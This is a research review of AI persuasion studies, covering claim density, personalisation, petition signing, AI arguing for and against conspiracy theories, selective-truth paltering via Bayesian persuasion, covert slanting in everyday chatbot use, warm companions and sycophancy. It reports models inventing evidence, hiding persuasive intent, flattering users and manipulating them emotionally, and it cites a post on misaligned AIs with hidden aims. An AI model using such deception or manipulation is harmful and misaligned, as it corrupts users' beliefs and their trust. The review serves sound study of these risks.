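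This is strong evidence, but it isn't proof that the claims did the persuading. Each of the 13 points is an average over many conversations, which hides most of the differences between individual listeners. More importantly, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. They did randomly assign the speed limit, which shows that length and pace matter, but the limit reduced words and claims together and also gave listeners more time to think of objections. When the researchers put words and claims into the same statistical model, claims were the better predictor. This supports the role of claims, but it can't fully separate the effects of two things that rise and fall together.

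The tie is slightly awkward for the theory. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five with coaching. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they were doing something useful that a count of claims doesn't capture. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could be due to chance.

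### Why the number of claims might matter

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations but can't tell from their data which are correct. Each claim might add a little to the listener's confidence. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces this listener, in which case most of the other claims have no effect. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing them.

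Whether it is fair to persuade someone with many claims depends partly on why the claims work. A listener who hears thirty claims and changes their mind because of one good one may be reasoning well, but a listener who is impressed by the number of claims is relying on a mental shortcut. A persuader who exploits that shortcut is manipulating the listener, even if every claim is true. An experiment could help distinguish the two cases by keeping the listener's favourite argument fixed and varying the number of weaker ones around it.

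The evidence for some other explanations is weaker. In the quiz study that gave human persuaders a financial incentive, emphatic language statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead over humans. But in the contests, the AI used less emphatic language than the humans, and adjusting for this didn't reduce its lead. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

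The best evidence that more facts don't always make an AI more persuasive comes from Chen and colleagues. They gave their models the same fact-based instruction that had made the models of early 2025 more persuasive, and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped some models and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 17.4 points under a plain instruction and by 20.3 points under the fact-based one. For GPT-5, also a later model, the increase fell from 20.4 points to 11.0.

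Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed no more in conversations where sources and numbers were more prominent, but considerably more in those where the model suggested a concrete action. A model may wait to suggest an action until the listener is already starting to agree, so this doesn't show that suggesting one changes minds. The result for sources and numbers doesn't directly contradict the claim-density results, because the AI rated how prominent the evidence was, and a model can make dozens of checkable claims without naming a source.

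Persuasion also depends on what listeners think of the speaker, not just on the text. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side in politics.

### Fitting the message to the person

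Many fears about AI persuasion concern personalisation, the tailoring of a message to one person's character or circumstances. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added only 0.4 points, and no version of it added more than a point. The researchers gave models the listener's initial rating of the issue and their reasons for it in their own words. Some versions also used nine other details, such as age, ideology and party.

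*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more worrying conclusion from seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3. In one pair, one advertisement was aimed at outgoing people and the other at reserved people. Preference for the outgoing version rose by 0.4 standard deviations with each standard deviation of extraversion (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more outgoing than five in six people). Results were similar for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

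The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues mainly compared messages that suited a person with messages meant for somebody else. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised persuasion with ordinary persuasion. Suppose people rate a general message 50 out of 100, one that suits them 52, and one meant for the opposite personality 44. The gap between the suitable and unsuitable messages is 8 points, but a campaign that switched from general to personalised messages would gain only 2.

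In two studies of charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that wrongly personalised messages consistently did worse than general ones. Correctly personalised messages did better than general ones in only one of the studies. Personalisation can therefore backfire when the persuader is wrong about someone, and an experiment with accurate personal data won't reveal this.

The studies also measured different things. People can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds or spending money. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version, people still gave better ratings to messages that suited them, but the match had no clear effect on what they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual opinion change as separate outcomes for the same reason, citing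 experiments in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Conversation probably further reduces the advantage of having personal information about someone in advance. An advertisement can only be tailored using information collected beforehand, but a chatbot can ask people what they think, and most will state their main objection within a message or two. Even a conversation that starts without background facts is therefore quite personal, and adding those facts may make little difference.

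Field evidence so far also points to small effects. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms, using three models and three ways of tailoring text to four demographic groups. The tailored advertisements didn't attract significantly more engagement than untailored ones. Clicks are a crude measure of persuasion, though many advertisers pay for them.

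None of this shows that personalisation can't work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, make this point about their earlier experiment, in which tailoring political messages to people's demographic details gave no benefit. They had tested one model with one type of instruction, and thought better models or methods might succeed. I think the 0.4 points is a good estimate for a short political chat in which the AI has a few survey answers. An assistant that has read somebody's messages for a year knows far more about them, and these experiments don't cover that case.

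### From agreement to action

The studies so far have mostly measured what people say they believe. Getting people to act seems to work differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked for about seven minutes with a model that was trying to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

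Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also led people to give the organisation about 5% more of a small bonus payment.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight instructions given to the model. The instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments gained 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques gained the most, at 23.7 points.

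People's own reports fit this pattern. Instructions that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more (the correlation was 0.85 in the second experiment), but feeling they had learned something was not associated with signing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear correlation (0.18) between an instruction's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight instructions, the result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. All eight instructions also produced a good number of signatures, which leaves little variation to explain. The finding that factual information did poorly at producing signatures is more informative, because the researchers planned that comparison before the second experiment and the result matched the first.

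The most likely explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly from those who did. Someone who already worries about child poverty doesn't need a long list of facts about it, and may only need a reason to act now. Political scientists have long distinguished persuading opponents from mobilising supporters, and AI seems capable of both. An experiment that measured only opinions would largely miss the effect on supporters.

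This is why, in the charity contest, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI focus on what a donation achieves instead of listing many facts about the cause. Yet listeners rated the AI furthest ahead of the canvassers on helping them form a concrete plan to give, where it led by 15 points, compared with 10 for information about a donation's impact. The model may have used techniques that nobody asked it to use. But it was ahead on all seven techniques that listeners rated, so the listeners it persuaded may simply have rated it highly on everything.

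Signing a petition is free and takes a minute. Persuading someone to make a larger sacrifice might require different methods again. Nobody yet knows whether the techniques that persuaded people to sign here would also get someone to vaccinate a child or change how they vote.

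## Persuading with falsehoods and with selected truths

If an AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it matters a lot whether those facts have to be true. Truth might give a persuader an advantage, because true claims usually have more and better evidence, and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. But a persuader who is free to invent evidence can produce whatever fact the listener would find most convincing.

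### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore can't change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely seen evidence that was good enough and addressed their own reasons.

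Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Most of them then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which tried to refute the evidence they had given. The control group chatted with the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

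The conversations took about eight minutes and reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, the persuasive effect was 16.8 points. After discussing their theory with the AI, 27% of people ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted the same participants ten days and two months later. By contrast, opinions on British policy had mostly returned to where they started within a month of a conversation with GPT-4o. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments about policy but have little reason to believe a piece of evidence again once they have learned why it fails.

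The analysis later needed correcting. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told *Science*, which had published the article, that they had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. *Science* warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* while it evaluated the corrected results. In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and still lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

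Other experiments support the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations also weakened beliefs about election fraud among Republicans, most of all among those who had held them most firmly.

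A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. But the 2024 experiments included no AI arguing for the conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether a dishonest persuader would have done just as well. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the AI did not reduce their belief. This weakly suggests that truth mattered, but it is based on only a couple of dozen people, and the AI may simply have agreed with them.

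### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that compared AI arguing for conspiracy theories with AI arguing against them. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75, so the AI had room to move them in either direction and similar people heard each side. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

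The researchers used GPT-4o in the first three experiments, beginning with a version they had retrained to remove its safeguards, and newer models in the fourth. They had no control group because neutral chats had barely changed such beliefs in earlier work. The table therefore shows the change in average belief, in points, from before the conversation to after it.

| Model | Instruction about evidence | Rise when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
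|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent it | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. Among the newer models, Gemini did better when it argued against the theories and Claude did somewhat better when it argued for them, so truth had no consistent advantage on average. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more on average. This is only a hint that false claims weren't essential to raising belief, because the models differ in many other ways.

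The averages don't show that large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for theirs. Arguing for a theory made many people think there might be something in it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment. Some people did become much more convinced of a theory. For example, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

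In the first two experiments, people also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and found it less adversarial, when it argued for the theory. Trust in AI rose whether the AI had argued against the theory or misled people by arguing for it. In the first experiment, trust rose slightly more when the AI had argued for the theory, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. This is probably because everyone had picked a theory they half believed, so an AI that argued for it was agreeing with them.

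After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told each participant who had heard it that the AI had probably given them false information. A second AI, which had the transcript, then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. The new beliefs were therefore easy to correct, but few victims of a real deception are told about it and given a point-by-point rebuttal within minutes. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted for two months without correction.

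### What happened when the AI had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief, but it raised belief by roughly two thirds less. Part of this drop came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. Often it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as when it could invent evidence.

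The participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second, so the two experiments are not perfectly comparable. This age difference doesn't affect the comparison within the third experiment, 4.6 points against 11.0. Truth had an advantage there because of the restriction on the persuader, not because of the listeners' ability to spot lies.

GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without the instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Average belief fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction to argue for the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations. A highly capable model can therefore decline to mislead people, but only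 if its developer makes it.

### What people would pass on to others

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. After the AI had argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2.

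Arguing for a theory had much less effect than arguing against it. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion of people who would share a supporting post by a little under 9 percentage points, though these increases could be due to chance, and Gemini produced no clear change. In the conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory affected posting about three times as much.

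Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, a false belief may spread less easily from person to person than its correction. That would help public discussion, but it would offer less protection when people act on a belief without stating it publicly, as they do when they vote.

### What listeners notice

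Listeners' suspicions gave them little protection against falsehoods in the contests between AI and human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers had almost nothing to do with how accurate the partner had been. The correlation between the answers and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in listeners' suspicions.

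Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and changes in their opinions were about as strongly associated with both. Errors in the fact-checking would weaken the measured correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. It would have to be many times stronger for listeners' suspicions to protect them much.

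This is less surprising given that the AI made dozens of checkable claims in 15 minutes, and few listeners could have checked more than one or two. By contrast, the people in the quiz study, who began to discount Claude, already knew some of the answers.

An AI's manner can also make people less wary. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

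### Steering with true statements

A persuader can create a false belief without making any false claims. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of the theories was accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

Costello and colleagues use the term paltering for creating a false impression with true statements. The persuader can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Suppose a water company changed its filters in March and forty people in the town fell ill in April. Someone told only these two facts may conclude that the company poisoned its customers, even if forty people fall ill there every April.

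The kinds of persuasion that worry Linch include misleading truths and a less obvious method, choosing what evidence to gather. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain from that choice, even against a perfectly rational listener. The economist Tadepalli draws on their model in *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about the dangers of persuasive AI.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which forensic tests to run, which witnesses to call and what to ask the experts.

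With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than 50%. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always flags the guilty and also flags innocent people with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge can work out what a flag means using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

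P(guilty, given a flag) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for a conviction, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the probability is exactly 50%. If she needed slightly more, the prosecutor could flag slightly fewer innocent people.)

The prosecutor hasn't deceived her about the probabilities. She thinks a flagged defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and half of flagged defendants are. She thinks everyone else is innocent, and they are. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the share of defendants who are guilty.

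The judge's knowledge of the method also limits what the prosecutor can do. If the judge convicts a share *q* of defendants, and each of them is at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5 × *q* can't be more than 0.3, the share of all defendants who are guilty, so *q* can't be more than 0.6. If the prosecutor flagged half of the innocent along with all of the guilty, 65 of every 100 defendants would have flags, but only 46% of those 65 would be guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone.

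Still, being right about probabilities does her little good. She gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She could have been right just as often by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of none, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

### A judge who doesn't know the method

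The theory applies to listeners who understand how the persuader generates the information, as Kamenica (2019) explains in a review of later work. A listener who doesn't understand this can end up far more mistaken than the judge.

Suppose the judge hears about one forensic test, which always flags the guilty and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent. A positive result should raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%, and she convicts. But suppose the prosecutor secretly ran ten such tests on each defendant and reported only a positive one. If the tests' errors are independent, 89% of innocent defendants will fail at least one test (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the probability of guilt after a reported positive is only about 32%. The judge convicts about 92 of every 100 defendants. Although every result she hears is genuine, she believes that roughly two thirds of the defendants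 she convicts are guilty, when fewer than a third are.

The prosecutor's silence about the other tests isn't enough by itself to mislead the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he gains nothing from being allowed to withhold results if she knows which investigation he carried out and can verify what he reports. A judge who knew about all ten tests would ask about the missing nine.

People who talk to a chatbot rarely know how many facts it left out for each one it mentioned, or whether someone has told it which side to take. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI always argued for one side, but participants rated it near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased. People could try to protect themselves by assuming that every persuader selects its evidence, but they would have to guess how heavily. A judge who wrongly suspected that ten tests had been run, when there had been only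 one, would acquit people who had a 68% chance of being guilty.

Selecting facts isn't always manipulation, since every argument leaves something out. The AI that talked people out of conspiracy theories in 2024 also made a one-sided case, but people who gave up a false theory would probably still reject it after seeing the rest of the evidence. The judge, however, would change most of her verdicts if she learned about the other nine tests. A persuader who relies on the listener not knowing facts that would change their mind is manipulating them, and one who aims to create a false belief is also deceiving them, even if every statement is true.

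Misleading people with selected truths is also harder to catch than lying. A fact-checker who checked each of the prosecutor's reports would find no errors, and would have to know what the prosecutor had left out to see the problem. Costello and colleagues expect that AI systems built to detect deception might have similar trouble.

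## Influence that grows with trust and long use

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows that the prosecutor wants convictions. Someone who has used the same AI assistant every day for a year has no similar warning about its aims, and has good reason to believe what it tells them. The assistant could change their mind without a brilliant argument because they no longer ask it to justify what it says.

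### How people stop checking

Trust usually begins with questions whose answers people can check. The assistant finds a train or explains a tax form, and if it is wrong, the user soon finds out. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes and one answer in 200 is wrong. A user who checks everything will find about one error in every 33 hours of checking, so most sensible people will stop checking unless a lot is at stake.

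They may then start asking about things they can't check, such as whether a politician is honest. They may also let the assistant choose and summarise their news, as in Barnes's assistant test. The assistant then affects the evidence they reason from as well as their conclusions. If a summary leaves something out, they are unlikely to see it elsewhere, because most of what they read comes through the assistant.

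Asking an assistant for the other side of an argument may not help. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes expects assistants trained on user feedback to learn that people reward strong arguments for what they already think and weak arguments against it.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post about AI systems with hidden aims, argues that trusting the AI will be in people's own interest, and rejects the usual picture of the persuader as a salesman. It argues that the main question is whether people will notice when something the AI tells them is off. It also cites the blogger Dynomight, who came to take AI persuasion more seriously and listed five mistakes in his earlier thinking. He now thinks that people are more persuadable than he had supposed, that the AI would be everywhere, that it could be completely honest and candid, that giving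 it up would be painful, and that everyone else would be using it. The first point is about human psychology, but the other four are mostly about the place an AI would have in people's lives, which doesn't depend on how well it argues.

### Unlimited time for each person

Barnes supports her point about the shortage of personal attention with evidence that brief contact has little effect. Canvassing and similar attempts to change Americans' politics mostly have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, but people had often seen only minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, though this is hard to measure, and an AI system could spend as much time as they do with each of millions of people.

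Regular contact could also make up for the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a single conversation. Suppose each weekly conversation shifts someone by 2 points, and 80% of the accumulated change survives until the following week. The total after *n* weeks is:

2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8)

This gives 2 points after the first conversation and 8.3 after the eighth, and it never exceeds 10. Influence that fades quite quickly could therefore still build up to five times the effect of a single conversation, if later conversations work as well as the first. They may not, since Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz study shrank with each question.

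### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether influence builds up in everyday use. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from three American states. For the first four weeks, they paid the voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

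The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

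Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was growing.

Part of the explanation is that participants rarely saw the arguments. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of those conversations. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. With so few repetitions, the experiment could hardly have shown the build-up calculated above.

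But the rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers also used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments may have been too short. In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

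People who had received the hidden arguments also partly noticed them. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it as much as the others did.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could change many minds by slipping propaganda into unrelated conversations. It is less informative about an assistant that filters what people read, because this chatbot added arguments without hiding any information. Participants had also used it for only a month before the arguments began, and they knew they were in a study.

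A smaller test in the same project more closely resembles a user asking a slanted assistant for information. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, probably because people were actually discussing the subject.

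A slanted assistant's opportunity to influence people would depend on what they ask it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote, but about one in 17 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and conversations like these would give a slanted assistant a chance to shape what people know.

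Repeated open discussion has also not shown a growing effect. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The participants' convictions stayed largely stable. Those who trusted language models more also reported changing their opinions more, which fits the idea that trust matters, but other differences between people could explain it.

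The Italian conversations in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) were a poor test of trust in an adviser. The models were told to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, and on-screen prompts encouraged people to challenge the model. Every participant talked to an AI, so there was no control group, and fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

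### Companions and attachment

An AI companion gains influence through affection, which does not depend on the companion being right. People care what their friends think, tell them things they would not tell an adviser, and may avoid an argument that could damage the friendship.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such attachment develops. The researchers made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warm versions joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

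At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People were also sadder to stop talking to the warm versions, by about 6 points on average. This sadness, a sign of attachment, grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off.

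About 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people who have personal conversations with a warm AI. A month of talking to a warm AI did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

One belief did seem to change with repeated exposure. After a month, people who had talked to a warm version were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious than people who had talked to a cold one. After a single conversation, the difference was less than a point and could have been due to chance. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or short trial, so the comparison between the two trials is less secure than the others. Still, the belief could be useful to companies. Barnes imagined firms that faced unwelcome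 regulation trying to win sympathy by having their companions tell users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down.

These results don't show that attached users adopt a companion's other opinions. Kirk and colleagues measured people's feelings and beliefs about AI, and the companions didn't try to change anyone's politics. It is therefore still unclear whether a companion can influence its user as much as a spouse can, as in Barnes's test.

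Companions may also be less addictive than people fear. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But the review also cites an audit in which five of six companion apps emotionally manipulated users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving, which increased engagement.

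*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

### Agreement, flattery and isolation

An assistant can also win trust by agreeing with people, and models that tend to tell users what they want to hear are called sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

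They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that was willing to disagree. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added another experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion.

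These people trusted the AI more when its judgement was worse, much as participants in the first conspiracy experiment did. Developers who train models on users' approval risk strengthening this tendency. Sycophancy alone is not very useful to someone with an agenda, because it mostly makes people surer of what they already think, including, in extreme cases according to media reports, their delusions. But it could build trust that someone later uses for another purpose.

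Barnes worries more about what would happen if whole communities chose AI systems that agreed with them. In her view, ideologies already compete for followers, and those that encourage followers to spread the message and keep their children loyal tend to grow. At present, this growth is limited because children often drift away and converts pass the message on imperfectly. An AI tutor that taught one creed to every child, or a virtual preacher always available to strengthen people's faith, could remove these limits.

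People would then have good reason to avoid other groups' AI systems, because those systems might convert them. Each group might let only its own AI filter what its members and their children saw. Barnes fears this could lead to isolated groups that can't reason or cooperate with one another, or to a very stable dictatorship if a state controlled the filters. She cites evidence that many parents might want such protection: in surveys, about a quarter of British people and 40% of Americans said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing political side.

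This chain of events is speculative, and Barnes herself is cautious about it. She notes that people have often wrongly predicted a decline in public reasoning, and that social media probably hasn't increased polarisation. The conspiracy experiments also showed that an AI can lead people away from firmly held beliefs. For people to become isolated, developers would have to sell AI systems that don't challenge such beliefs, and people would have to choose them.

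### When it is reasonable to defer

People can sometimes reasonably rely on an AI they can't check. Most patients can't check their surgeon's decisions either, and they would be worse off if they tried. An adviser can earn trust fairly through a long record of correct answers, because the user can inspect that record, but it may not cover the question at hand.

Suppose a user thinks it 90% likely that an assistant is honest about everything, and 10% likely that it is honest about everything except its maker's business. It then answers 1,000 questions about trains and taxes correctly. Let *p* be the probability of such a record, which is the same in both cases. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the assistant is completely honest are now:

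(0.9 × *p*) / (0.1 × *p*) = 9 to 1

The odds are the same as before, because the user has learned a lot about the assistant's competence but nothing about whether it is honest about its maker. They have good reason to trust it about trains, but no more reason than on the first day to trust it about a law that would break up the company that made it.

Occasional checks only help if the assistant slants its answers often. A user who checks a random 5% of answers has a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten slanted answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only a 5% chance of catching the slant if it appears in just one answer. An assistant that was honest except on one important occasion would probably go undetected.

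Deference is most reasonable when the adviser has a good record on the same kind of question and no hidden stake in the answer, and when someone, not necessarily the user, would discover its mistakes. Patients can trust surgeons partly because colleagues, regulators and courts examine the results.

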